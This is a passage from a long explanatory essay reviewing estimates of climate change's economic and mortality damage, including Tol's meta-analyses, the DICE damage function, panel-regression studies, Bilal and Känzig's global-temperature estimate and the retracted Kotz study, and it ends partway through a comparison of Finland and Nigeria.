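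Their total includes the cost of adaptation as well as the deaths that remain:

cost = value of a statistical life × change in deaths + change in spending on adaptation.

"Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs and Benefits" estimates that, under high emissions, climate change would cause 73 more deaths per 100,000 people each year by the end of the century, with the middle half of its results between 6 and 101. It puts the full cost, including the cost of adaptation, at about 3.2% of world GDP. Ignoring adaptation and income growth would overstate the number of deaths by a factor of about three.

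The high-emissions scenario is RCP8.5, so these figures are for far more warming than current policies are likely to cause. For moderate emissions, Carleton and colleagues put the harm from deaths at about $17 per extra tonne of CO2, but the middle half of their results runs from a gain of $25 to a loss of $54, so even the direction of the global effect is uncertain. They also acknowledge a weakness in the adaptation estimates, which compare places that already differ in income and climate, and no modern population has lived through a change from one climate to another.

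#### Recent projections

Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone (2026), in *Human Health*, applied the same approach to a warming path that reaches about 2.1°C in 2050 and 3°C in 2100. They project an average of 1.4 more deaths per 100,000 people in 2050, or 10.7 if incomes did not grow. They also project about 391,000 more deaths a year in poorer countries and 39,000 more in richer ones, and news reports have repeated the total of 430,000. That total does not match the average rate, because 1.4 deaths per 100,000 in a world of a little over 9 billion people comes to about 130,000, less than a third as many.

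Either figure would be a small share of all deaths. Ritchie calculates that an increase of 6 deaths per 100,000 in India would mean about 100,000 more deaths a year by 2050, when about 14.6 million people are likely to die there each year.

In Europe, Masselot, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change*, studied 854 cities. They separated the effect of warming from that of an ageing population by comparing each projection with one in which people age but temperatures stay as they were in 2000–2014. If people do not adapt to heat, the net effect under a high-emissions scenario is:

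| Global warming | Extra deaths per 100,000 people per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 3.5 | −8.6 to 22.7 |
| 3°C | 17.2 | −6.2 to 53.4 |
| 4°C | 41.7 | 9.6 to 81.4 |

The central estimate is a net loss of life at every level of warming, but the range includes a net gain at every level except 4°C. Northern Europe is an exception, with slightly fewer deaths projected through the century. Grover-Kopec and colleagues project over 70 fewer deaths per 100,000 in parts of Scandinavia by 2050, whereas Masselot and colleagues project between 6 and 10 fewer in Norway, Sweden and Finland. One possible reason for the difference is that Carleton's method uses annual death records, which Ritchie notes may miss the effects of short spells of extreme temperature.

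Deaths are also an incomplete measure of health. Gould, Heft-Neal and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Extremes Impact Mortality and Morbidity Differently*, project that changing temperatures will reduce deaths in California by 0.32% by mid-century but increase emergency department visits by 0.46%. An estimate that prices only deaths would count these changes as a gain.

The newer global projections point to a small net increase in deaths by mid-century, not the forecast drop of 850,000. They include large falls in some cold countries and large rises in hot, poor ones. The net increase grows as warming continues.

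### How the finding of a net benefit rose and fell

In 2009, Tol published a review of 14 estimates of how climate change affects global welfare. The curve he fitted to them showed net gains for warming of up to about 2°C and losses beyond that. This finding spread widely. Bob Ward of LSE's Grantham Research Institute traces a magazine article by Matt Ridley to it. The article claimed that climate change had done more good than harm so far and would probably continue to do so for most of the century.

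Tol (2014), in *Correction and Update*, explained that two estimates in his table had lost their minus signs and that one of these errors had also affected the curve. A loss of 0.9% of GDP had become a gain of 0.9%.

Ward notes that even with the minus signs restored, the curve still showed a net benefit up to about 2°C of warming. The benefit disappeared only when Tol added seven more estimates, two that he had overlooked and five that were more recent.

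The gains had depended largely on a single estimate. In 2002, Tol had calculated that 1°C of warming would bring a gain of 2.3% of income, while most studies of 2.5°C found losses of around 1.5%. A simple curve that passes through those two points, and through zero when there is no warming, is

effect (% of income) = 4.23 × warming − 1.93 × warming².

This curve shows gains up to 2.2°C of warming. Without the 2002 estimate, the older data would have produced almost no gain.

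The 2014 correction also contained errors. Ward (2014) told the journal that the correction listed two estimates at 2.9°C and 5.4°C of warming when the correct figures were 2.3°C and 4.8°C. The journal published a second correction in 2015.

### What the later meta-analysis found

Tol's 2024 meta-analysis combines 69 estimates from 39 studies. He fitted several curves to them and averaged the curves, giving more weight to those that fitted better. The central estimate is now a loss at every level of warming.

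At 2.5°C of warming, the average person would feel as if she had lost 1.7% of her income. This widely quoted figure is the simple average of 13 estimates, which range from a 0.1% gain to a 5.2% loss. The fitted curve gives a loss of 1.4%. Twelve of the 13 estimates date from 2006 or earlier, and some are partly based on others, so they are weaker evidence than 13 recent, independent estimates would be. Tol finds that estimates have become more pessimistic over the years, but the trend is not statistically significant.

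The uncertainty is large, and larger for losses than for gains. For each degree of warming, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, grows by about 1.4% of GDP on the side of losses and 1% on the side of gains. At 2.5°C, the range within one standard deviation of the curve runs from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 1%. Tol writes that this range is too wide to be very confident that the overall effect is negative. Surveys of experts give the largest losses and statistical studies the smallest, but he finds no statistically significant difference between the methods below 4°C. These results show that the data cannot separate the possibilities, not that warming is harmless.

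Some of the optimistic results also depend on strong assumptions. One 2015 study found a gain of 5.1% at 4.6°C, but it assumed that people and capital could move freely to places that warming had made more productive. When Tol left out this study and the most pessimistic one, the central estimate became worse for warming above 3°C.

Most of the studies also omit some sectors. When Tol filled those gaps in the nine studies that report results by sector, the average loss at 2.5°C rose from 1.58% to 2.71% of income, an increase of 72%. In an earlier version (Tol 2022), which used eight studies, the increase was 63%. This method assumes that a sector matters as much in the studies that omit it as in those that measure it, and it leaves out effects that none of the studies priced.

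Tol thinks the true loss is unlikely to be much larger than the published estimates. He argues that it could be only if the missing effects were harmful and researchers had overlooked the most important effects for more than 40 years. But researchers can know about an effect for decades without being able to price it. War and social unrest are examples, and either could cause a loss many times larger than those in the table. The meta-analysis is better evidence about the effects economists can measure than about the worst that could happen.

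### Why past gains do not settle the question

In *A Scorecard for Humanity*, Tol estimates that climate change between 1900 and 2025 was mostly a net benefit, which rose to about 1.5% of GDP per year. CO2 fertilisation contributes 0.8%, and savings on heating exceed the extra cost of cooling by about 0.4%. Fewer deaths from cold add to the benefit. Water stress subtracts about 0.2% and damage to ecosystems about 0.1%.

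These results come from a model applied to the past century. Tol says no one has directly observed the total economic effect of past climate change, and he presents the results as hypotheses to test.

Even if warming so far has brought a net benefit, further warming could still do harm. The total effect compares today's climate with that of 1900, but decisions about future emissions depend on the effect of additional warming. In Tol's projection, the net benefit shrinks and becomes a net cost after 2070. Measured from today's climate, that is a loss of about 1.5% of GDP by then, even though the total effect since 1900 would only have fallen to zero.

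The simple curve that reproduced the 2009 finding has the same property. It peaks at 1.1°C and then declines, although the total remains positive until 2.2°C. If its warming is measured from pre-industrial times, the world passed the peak some time ago, and each further tenth of a degree makes people worse off. Some of the original studies measured warming from a more recent date, which would move the peak to a slightly higher temperature. Either way, a net gain so far is not a reason to expect a gain from warming of nearly 3°C.

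### The DICE damage function

The best-known damage function belongs to DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. The US government has used DICE to calculate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one extra tonne of CO2. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version, which builds the loss at 3°C of warming from three parts. Their 2023 working paper gives more precise figures.

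| Part | Loss at 3°C (% of output) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Published damage estimates | 1.62 | A synthesis of many studies |
| Tipping points | 1.00 | One study from 2021 |
| Other missing effects | 0.50 | The modellers' judgement |
| **Total** | **3.12** | |

Barrage and Nordhaus assume that each part grows with the square of the warming, which gives

loss = 0.003467 × (warming in °C)².

The function gives a loss of 0.7% at today's 1.4°C of warming and 2.9% at the 2.9°C expected under current policies, so the further warming would reduce output by about 2.2%. The invented function used earlier, in which the loss is 1% times the square of the warming, gives losses about three times as large.

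Barrage and Nordhaus call the 0.5% a "judgmental adjustment" for uncertainty, effects that nobody has reliably measured, and recent research that their synthesis left out. They give no calculation for it. The 1% for tipping points comes from a model, but it depends on a single study of events that have never happened in a modern economy. The 1.62% has the most evidence, but Barrage and Nordhaus warn that the studies generally omit extreme events, species loss, ocean acidification and social unrest.

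The shape of the curve is also a choice. The formula has no term that could make mild warming beneficial, so it gives a loss for any warming above the pre-industrial level. DICE therefore cannot show whether a little warming is good for the economy. It also leaves out how fast the temperature changes. Barrage and Nordhaus attach a "warning label" to its use above 4°C, where there is very little evidence.

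Successive versions of the function have produced larger loss estimates. The coefficients in *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) imply a loss at 3°C of 1.3% in the 1992 version, 2.0% in a revision of the 2016 version and 3.1% in the 2023 version. Much of the latest increase came from adding tipping points and raising the judgmental adjustment, so it reflects changes in what the modellers chose to include as well as in measured damage.

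Other bottom-up models give much larger losses. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) derives damage functions from models of physical impacts. Its medium estimates put the loss from 3°C of warming at 10–12% of GDP by 2100, more than three times the loss in DICE. These estimates leave out health and tipping points, so the difference would probably grow if both models covered the same effects. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, by Kevin Rennert and colleagues, uses separate damage functions for four sectors. Replacing the 2016 DICE function with these raised the estimated harm from an extra tonne of CO2 from $59 to $80.

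Steve Keen and colleagues point out in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) that DICE could not produce an economic collapse even with a much steeper damage function. The model takes population and technical progress as given, so warming cannot slow either.

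## Estimating the effect from economic records

To make top-down estimates, economists look at how GDP changed in unusually hot or cold years. GDP reflects lost harvests, slower work and washed-out roads whether or not anyone has studied them separately, so these estimates include effects that sectoral totals leave out because nobody has priced them. They still omit deaths and damage to nature. The main difficulty is telling how much of a change in output was caused by temperature, which changes alongside many other things.

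### How a panel regression works

Hot countries are poorer on average, but that proves little about the effect of heat, because hot and cold countries also differ in their histories, institutions and natural resources. In *Climate Determinism Reborn*, Tol (2025) finds both poor and rich regions at every temperature except the very highest.

Economists therefore use a panel, a table with one row for each country in each year. They ask whether a country grows more slowly in years that are hotter than normal for that country. A typical equation is

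growth(i, t) = b₁ × T(i, t) + b₂ × T(i, t)² + c(i) + y(t) + e(i, t).

T is the average temperature of country i in year t, and e is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Most studies also control for rainfall. The country fixed effect, c(i), is a single number for each country that absorbs everything constant about it, such as its geography or colonial history. The year fixed effect, y(t), absorbs whatever affected all countries equally in that year, such as an oil shock. What remains is variation within each country from year to year, as *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics* (Pielke 2026) explains. India, for example, was hotter than usual in one year and cooler than usual in the next.

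Suppose a hot country warms by 0.6°C from one year to the next and its growth falls from 4% to 3%. Over the same period, a cold country warms by 0.2°C and its growth falls from 2% to 1.4%. The country effects remove the permanent differences between the two countries. The year effects remove the changes they share, which are 0.2°C of warming and 0.6 points of lost growth. That leaves the hot country with an extra 0.4°C of warming and an extra 0.4 points of lost growth, so the estimate is a loss of one percentage point of growth per degree.

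Year effects keep economists from attributing losses from a financial crisis to the weather. But they also remove any harm that a warm year does everywhere at once, and the largest recent estimate of the damage from warming comes from including that harm.

### The 13°C curve

Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken applied this method to 125 countries between 1950 and 2003 in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (2012). They found no clear effect in rich countries. In poor countries, a year that was 1°C hotter cut growth by about 1.4 percentage points, according to Tol, who calculates that this would reduce income by a factor of four over a century.

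Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel instead let the effect depend on how hot a country already is. In *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production* (2015), they used data from 166 countries between 1960 and 2010. With growth measured in percentage points, their estimate of b₁ is about 1.27 and their estimate of b₂ about −0.049. The effect of one more degree is therefore

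change in growth = 1.27 − 0.098 × T.

On this curve, the marginal effect of warming on growth is zero at an average temperature of 13°C, where growth peaks. One more degree adds about 0.8 percentage points to growth in a country that averages 5°C and subtracts about 1.2 points in one that averages 25°C.

Most hot countries are also poor, so it matters little for the past whether poverty or heat makes a country vulnerable. It matters a great deal for the future, because a country that grows rich will largely escape the damage if poverty is the cause, but not if heat is.

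Burke and colleagues combined their curve with RCP8.5, the very high emissions scenario, and projected that warming would leave world income per person 23% below the baseline in 2100. Barker notes in *Global Non-Linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production* that this is about nine times William Nordhaus's 2018 estimate. Part of the 23% comes from using RCP8.5, which modellers have since dropped, but most of it depends on assuming that a hotter climate slows growth every year for the rest of the century.

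### Whether the damage compounds

A single hot year shows how a growth effect differs from a level effect. Suppose an economy normally grows by 2% a year, and a hot year reduces this to 1%. If heat affects only the level of output, the economy grows by about 3% in the next normal year and output returns to its old path. If heat affects growth itself, the economy grows by 2% in the next year and output stays 1% below its old path permanently.

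When the extra heat is permanent, the two assumptions soon give very different results. In the table, warming of 1°C lowers output by 1% in the first year. In the middle column, the effect builds up to 3% over ten years and then stops growing.

| Years after a permanent 1°C rise | Loss with a level effect | Loss that builds up and stops | Loss with a growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
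| 10 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 25 | 1% | 3% | 22% |
| 75 | 1% | 3% | 52% |

Economists can look for the rebound by adding the temperatures of earlier years to the equation. Dell and colleagues did this and found no full rebound in poor countries. When Burke and colleagues did it, their estimates became too imprecise to rule out either kind of effect.

In *The GDP-Temperature Relationship* (2021), Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton estimated 800 versions of the equation on part of the data used by Burke and colleagues, then checked how well each predicted the rest. Versions with no temperature effect predicted about as well as the best versions that had one. Among the best versions with a growth effect, the 95% range for the impact of climate change in 2100 ran from a loss of 84% of GDP to a gain of 359%. The versions with a level effect centred on losses of 1–3%. When they added the temperatures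 of earlier years, the results also pointed towards a level effect.

This test is hard to pass because wars, debt crises and commodity prices change growth far more from year to year than temperature does. Even if temperature has a real effect on growth, including it might not noticeably improve a forecast. But the test does show that the data can't be used to estimate that effect precisely.

*How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (Nath, Ramey and Klenow, 2024) gives a different reason to doubt permanent growth effects. Countries adopt each other's technology, which stops their growth rates from drifting apart for ever. Nath and colleagues also tracked output for several years after each temperature shock and accounted for the fact that hot years tend to follow one another. They found that the damage lasted for years but did not compound indefinitely. Their projected losses are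 three to five times as large as those from a pure level effect, but a quarter to a half of those from a growth effect. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026) reports Nath and colleagues' result as a loss of 2–3% of GDP for each permanent degree of warming.

The 13°C curve itself raises the same doubt. Taken literally, it implies that a country at 27°C grows 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than an otherwise identical country at 13°C (0.049 × 14²). Real growth rates show no such gap, so the country fixed effects must offset almost all of it. Tol objects that these fixed effects are factors nobody has explained. The curve may describe small departures from a country's usual temperature reasonably well but still be a poor guide to a permanent change of several degrees.

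Tol also objects that these studies explain a growth rate, which has no long-term trend, by the level of temperature, which does. Economists who use the change in temperature instead get effects about a hundred times smaller. But an equation that links growth to the change in temperature assumes a level effect from the start, so the smaller estimates are weaker evidence against compounding than they seem. Better evidence comes from the lack of a growth gap between hot and mild countries and from the tests with earlier years' temperatures. This evidence suggests that the 23% figure is too high as an estimate of how a country's own temperature affects its economy.

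### The estimate from global temperature

The studies above measure the effect of one country being hotter than usual, while Bilal and Känzig measured the effect of the whole planet being hotter than usual. They had to leave out year fixed effects, which would have absorbed any change in global temperature because it is the same for every country in a given year.

They first predicted each year's global temperature from temperatures at least two years earlier. The difference between the actual and predicted temperature is a "shock". Much of this variation is natural and comes from volcanic eruptions, the solar cycle and El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures around the world. Most shocks are between 0.1°C and 0.2°C, and the largest is about 0.3°C.

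For each number of years h from 0 to 10, they then estimated

log output(t + h) − log output(t − 1) = a(h) + θ(h) × shock(t) + controls.

The coefficient θ(h) measures how far output has moved h years after a shock. The controls include past growth, global recessions, commodity prices and US interest rates. Bilal and Känzig used two datasets and scaled the results to a shock of 1°C.

| | 173 countries, 1960–2019 | 43 countries, 1860–2019 |
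|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in output after a 1°C shock | 14%, after 6 years | 18%, after 5 years |
| 95% interval | 6–22% | 6–30% |
| Implied loss from a permanent 1°C | 22% | 34% |

The last row is higher because the shocks fade. Ten years after a 1°C shock, the planet is only about 0.5°C warmer than it would have been, so the fall in output reflects less than a full degree of lasting warming. To correct for this, Bilal and Känzig divided the total loss of output over the period by the total extra warmth. For example, if output averaged 11% lower than it would have been without the shock, and temperature averaged 0.5°C higher, the loss per permanent degree would be 22%.

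To project losses to 2100, they built the effect into a standard growth model. Warming makes the economy less productive, so people invest less, and the smaller stock of machines and buildings lowers output further, adding about a fifth to the loss. They assumed that warming has a lasting effect on the level of output rather than on its growth rate, so their result does not depend on the compounding that inflated earlier estimates.

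If warming reaches 3°C by 2100, the model projects that world GDP per person will be 53% below the baseline, with a 95% interval of 29% to 77%. Fitting the model to the longer dataset gives a loss of 61%. If the baseline grows by 2% a year, a 53% loss would still leave people about twice as rich as today, while a 77% loss would leave them no richer.

The 53% loss is for a further 2°C of warming after 2024, but current policies would lead to only about 1.5°C more. At Bilal and Känzig's rate of roughly 26% per degree, the loss from that 1.5°C would be around 40%. At the 2–3% per degree that they attribute to Nath and colleagues, it would be 3% to 4.5%.

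#### Why global temperature might matter more

When Bilal and Känzig repeated their analysis using each country's own temperature, the estimated loss from a permanent 1°C rise fell to 3% and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap therefore comes from the measure of temperature, not from their other methods.

They attribute much of it to extreme weather. A heatwave in one country is only weakly related to conditions elsewhere, but warmer oceans put more moisture into the air and change rain and wind over large areas. After a global temperature shock scaled to 1°C, days of extreme heat became about five times as common. Extreme rainfall became over 50% more common, extreme wind nearly 40% and drought 15%. Shocks to a country's own temperature had much smaller effects on heat and drought and no significant effect on extreme rain or wind.

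Bilal and Känzig then estimated how much each kind of extreme weather reduces GDP. Together with local temperature, the four kinds account for just over half of the total effect, and the rest has no measured cause. Most of the damage followed changes in ocean temperature rather than land temperature. This fits their explanation, but they warn that the comparison is imprecise.

Timothy Neal, Ben Newell and Andy Pitman reached a similar result with a different method in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damages of severe warming* (2025). They added global weather to models that had used only each country's own weather, which raised the projected loss of world GDP by 2100 under very high emissions from about 11% to about 40%. One possible reason is trade, since a country whose harvest fails can import food more easily if harvests elsewhere are good. But Bilal and Känzig tested this and found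 that trade explains little of the gap, so the two studies agree more on the size of the damage than on its cause.

#### From a warm spell to a warmer century

Bilal and Känzig estimate the effect of 2°C of permanent warming from temporary shocks, typically of 0.1–0.2°C. They acknowledge that their estimate holds only if the effect stays proportional to the temperature change well beyond the range they observed. They found no sign that larger shocks did disproportionately more or less harm, but the largest was only about 0.3°C. The true loss could be larger because of tipping points or smaller because of adaptation.

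The kind of warming matters as well as the amount. Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, re-ran three well-known studies, including this one. In a summary of the paper, Curtin objects that the method treats 0.1°C of warming from El Niño as equivalent to 0.1°C from greenhouse gases. El Niño moves rain from some regions to others within months, so it could harm the economy in ways that slow warming would not. The temperature rise would then coincide with the damage rather than cause it.

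The two sides disagree about whether this happens in practice. Bilal and Känzig say their results barely change when they control for El Niño or volcanic eruptions. Curtin says the results based on data from 1960 onwards, which Bilal and Känzig use for their main projection, are sensitive to El Niño. He finds the results based on data from 1860 onwards more robust, but those data leave out many of the countries most sensitive to climate.

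The number of countries also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 173 share the same global temperature, so the data since 1960 contain only 60 yearly values of the shock. El Niño returns every two to seven years, so there were about 9 to 30 cycles in that time. Unrelated slumps after a few of them could noticeably change the result. Bilal and Känzig addressed this by dropping one year at a time and found that no single year was responsible for the result.

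Tol adds that a shock is a departure from the path people expected, whereas they can anticipate a century of warming. The growth model partly accounts for this, because the people in it foresee the damage and adjust their investment, but they can't change their crops, buildings or location.

Bilal and Känzig also calculate that world income per person would be more than 20% higher today if the planet had not warmed between 1960 and 2019. Spread over 59 years, that is a loss of only about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Ordinary fluctuations could hide a loss that small, so economists could have missed it, and nobody can confirm it from the growth record.

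The case that earlier studies missed some worldwide damage is stronger than the case for the 53% estimate. Year fixed effects remove any effect that all countries share in a given year, and there is a plausible physical reason to expect warmer oceans to cause such effects. But the estimate of their size is based on a few brief, natural warm spells.

### The retracted estimate of 19%

In April 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz published *The economic commitment of climate change*, which used 40 years of records from more than 1,600 regions within countries. They concluded that climate change would reduce income by 19% within 26 years, whatever people did about emissions, and estimated the damage at $38 trillion a year. The study spread quickly, and Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) describes its use by financial authorities.

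Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found that the result depended heavily on data from Uzbekistan. According to EHN's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*, the country's output in the data collapsed by 90% in 2000 and rebounded by 90% a decade later. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100. Pielke adds in *Too Big to Fail* that, with Uzbekistan removed, the projections were no longer statistically different from zero at any point this century.

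Three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) wrote the study. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to figures for 1995–1999 that had been converted at the wrong exchange rate. When the data switched to Uzbekistan's own statistics in 2000, the resulting large break looked like a collapse in output.

One small country could matter so much because observations further from the average have more influence on a regression. One year with growth 90 percentage points below normal affects the result as much as 30 years at similar temperatures with growth 3 points below normal. If that year is also unusually hot or cold, the regression attributes much of the apparent collapse to the weather.

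Christof Schötz raised a second problem in *Matters Arising* (2025). Regions of the same country tend to boom and slump together, so 20 regions don't provide 20 independent pieces of evidence. After properly correcting for this, Schötz found that the results were no longer statistically significant.

#### The revision and what it changed

In August 2025, Kotz and colleagues released a revised analysis. They corrected the Uzbek figures, removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, and added a control for long-term economic trends. They also allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The central estimate for mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the "likely" range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. A likely range conventionally has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

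*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they will submit a new version for review. No journal appears to have published it by December 2026.

The small change in the central estimate is only partly reassuring, because the estimate depends on the choice of controls as well as on the corrected data. Bearpark and colleagues got 6% when they only removed Uzbekistan, while Kotz and colleagues got 17% after correcting its data and changing the controls. Schötz also told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still does not account for strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. PIK (2025) replied that correlations weaken with distance, and that Kotz and colleagues had also tested a 1,000 km limit and grouping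 by country.

PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) explains that the 17%, which many readers have also misunderstood, is an average of regional percentage losses, weighted by population. A 30% loss in a poor region counts as much as a 30% loss in a rich region with the same number of people, although the rich region loses far more money. The revision increased the poorer regions' share of the damage, so the dollar figure fell by 16%, from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, while the percentage loss fell by only about 7%.

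EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the broader finding because the institute obtained losses of a similar size from different data. This is evidence that the Uzbek error does not explain the whole finding. But the institute uses the same kind of panel regression, so its estimates share any weakness in the method. The institute also reports an objection from Greg Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute that Kotz and colleagues added up effects over several years without letting them fade, which probably exaggerated the total.

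The retraction affects other estimates too. The US Congressional Budget Office used Kotz and colleagues' study as one source for its probability distribution of climate damage, which has an average loss of 4% of US GDP in 2100. According to Pielke's *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, the office noted that the study raised its estimates substantially.

#### A second case

After the Uzbek discovery, Hsiang said that anyone who works with data has a responsibility "to look at the data". In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, Pielke (2026) applies this advice to a 2025 study by Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin, who attributed $28 trillion of losses from extreme heat to 111 fossil fuel companies. In their data, output in 14 regions of Honduras rose by 76% to 395% in 2001, the year the data source changed. Removing those 14 observations, out of more than 20,000, cut the estimated loss by a third.

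Pielke also repeated Callahan and Mankin's calculation with different temperature scales. The loss was $28 trillion in Celsius, $43 trillion in Fahrenheit and $359 trillion in Kelvin. Callahan and Mankin had multiplied the temperature of hot spells by a region's average temperature, and the size of that product depends on the scale's zero point. A separate term for average temperature would have cancelled the difference, but they left it out of their projection.

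After correcting this and three other problems, Pielke gets totals ranging from a $2 trillion loss to a $5 trillion gain. Some of those corrections involve choices that Callahan and Mankin could reasonably dispute, and Pielke has invited them to reply. The correction for temperature scales is simpler, because a real loss cannot depend on the units used to measure temperature.

### Whether the records can answer the question at all

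Curtin and Burgess argue that even with good data, nobody can reliably estimate the economic damage of climate change from historical records, because the effect of temperature differs from place to place and changes over time.

El Salvador, a tropical country that relies on money sent home by emigrants, and Iraq, a desert state that relies on oil, have about the same average temperature and similar incomes. As Pielke describes, Curtin and Burgess find that hotter years go with higher GDP in El Salvador and lower GDP in Iraq. A single worldwide curve relating temperature to GDP averages these responses and may not describe either country. Using one curve also assumes that India in 1965 is a guide to India in 2015, even though people gained air conditioning and irrigation and moved out of farming in the decades between.

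Economists cannot estimate a separate effect for each country in each year, because they have only one observation for each and would have as many unknowns as data points. They therefore have to assume that the effect is the same across countries, years or both. Curtin and Burgess argue that any such assumption distorts the result.

In their replications, removing 6 of the more than 6,000 observations behind the 13°C curve shrank the estimated effect by about a quarter. Those six came from economic booms and collapses that coincided with unusual weather. Curtin gives the examples of Rwanda, where the genocide took place in a hot year, and Armenia, where the economy collapsed with the Soviet Union in a cold one. Because the regression pools data across countries, both events influence the estimate of how warming will affect the United States.

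Removing those six observations still leaves three quarters of the effect. A more serious problem is that the effect disappears in data after 2000, as Pielke reports. It may have faded because people adapted, it may never have been real, or two decades may be too short to detect it. We can't tell from the regression which explanation is right, and they have different implications for the future.

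Curtin and Burgess are right that the records cannot identify the effect without assumptions, but every statistical estimate needs some. An economist could, for example, assume that the effect changes gradually with income and climate, as Tamma Carleton and colleagues did for deaths, which would leave only a few unknowns. It matters more whether different reasonable assumptions lead to similar answers. For growth effects they clearly do not, as Newell and colleagues showed. For level effects of a country's own temperature, the answers are fairly close together, at a loss of a few per cent, but they diverge once economists try to include effects that all countries share.

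Pielke goes further and argues that no general relationship between average temperature and GDP exists, because farms and factories respond to local weather rather than a national average. He compares looking for one to studying how pay affects a baseball player's hitting by correlating team payrolls with team batting averages. This is a good reason to doubt that one formula fits all times and places. But a given amount of warming would still make world output higher or lower than it would otherwise be, even if no formula based on average temperature can predict the difference.

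#### The charge of climate determinism

Tol places these studies in a long and discredited tradition. Aristotle thought the climate of Greece made Greeks fit to rule, and Montesquieu thought much the same of France. In the early twentieth century, the geographer Ellsworth Huntington linked civilisation to temperate weather. Tol argues that economists have revived the idea, since a permanent growth effect means hot countries are poor largely because of their heat.

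His strongest evidence is historical. The 13°C curve implies that in a world 1°C cooler, Nigeria would have grown by 2.6% a year instead of 1.3%, and Britain would have grown more slowly than it did. Yet the world was cooler when the Industrial Revolution began, and growth accelerated in Britain rather than in Nigeria.

The comparison does not control for other differences between the two countries, as fixed effects are meant to do. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a large growth effect that has operated for centuries. It does not apply to level effects, because a degree of warming could lower output by a few per cent, or even by 20%, without climate determining which countries become rich. The objection is therefore much stronger against Dell and Burke than against Bilal and Känzig, whose estimate has other weaknesses.

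#### An unknown effect and a zero effect

In a short Marginal Revolution post, *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen remarked that the link from climate to GDP "does not seem to be working very well". Some readers took this to mean that climate change does little economic harm. Jabusch, an investment manager, replied in *ProMarket* that Curtin and Burgess make a claim about measurement, not about the size of the damage. He runs a firm that invests on this view of climate risk, but Curtin and Burgess reviewed his description of their paper, and Curtin writes that they are "*not* claiming that climate change is economically harmless".

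Economists describe an imprecise estimate as "not statistically different from zero", which is easy to mistake for evidence of no effect. Suppose a study finds a loss of 4%, with a 95% interval from a loss of 12% to a gain of 4%. The interval includes both zero and a loss of 8%, and the data are equally compatible with each. Better data might narrow the range around either figure. Until then, treating the effect as zero replaces the central estimate of a 4% loss with a more favourable number that has no better support.

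Despite the uncertainty, some of the large estimates are more believable than others. A specific error contributed to the 19% figure, and the 23% figure depends on a kind of compounding that later tests did not support. Bilal and Känzig's 53% has held up under more checks, but it depends on a long extrapolation. Even without these figures, the sectoral studies point to a loss of a few per cent at about 3°C from the effects that researchers have been able to price.

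Jabusch reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has recently relied on estimates that imply no damage. That is a mistake too, because if the records are too weak to support an estimated loss of 53%, they are also too weak to support an estimate of zero.

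## Which countries gain and which lose

Estimates of the total effect of warming range from small gains to losses of more than half of world output, but estimates of which countries will do worst vary much less. Cruz and Rossi-Hansberg (2024), in *The Economic Geography of Global Warming*, modelled a future with very high emissions and could not rule out either a 20% loss of average welfare by 2200 or no loss. Across that range, the main losers were Central America, Brazil, Africa and India.

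### Heat, poverty and farming

Farms depend directly on the weather, and farming makes up a larger share of output in poor countries. If warming cuts harvests by 10%, a country where farming is 25% of output loses 2.5% of its output, while a country where it is 2% loses 0.2%.

Most poor countries are already hot. Tol points out that as cities warm, temperate ones can learn from subtropical ones, and subtropical ones from tropical ones, but the hottest cities will have to invent their own solutions. Poverty makes adapting harder, because poor households and governments have less money for air conditioning, irrigation or sea walls, and weak governments are worse at completing large projects.

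To separate the effect of heat from that of poverty, the 2022 version of Tol's meta-analysis used 18 studies that report results for regions or countries. The fitted equation is

effect on a country (% of GDP) = constant + 1.87 × ln(income per person) − 0.39 × average temperature (°C).

The equation uses the natural logarithm (ln) of income, so the result depends on the ratio between two countries' incomes rather than the gap in dollars. A country with ten times the income of another does better by 1.87 × 2.303, or about 4.3 points of GDP. A country that is 10°C hotter does worse by 3.9 points. The constant differs from study to study, so the equation gives the difference between two countries but not the gain or loss of either.

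In 2010, income per person was about $46,000 in Finland, 20 times the $2,300 in Nigeria. Finland's average temperature is about 2°C and Nigeria's is about 27°C.

| | Calculation | Finland's advantage (points of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 1.87 × ln(20) | 5.6 |
| Cooler climate | 0.39 × 25 | 9.8 |
| **Total** | | **15.4** |

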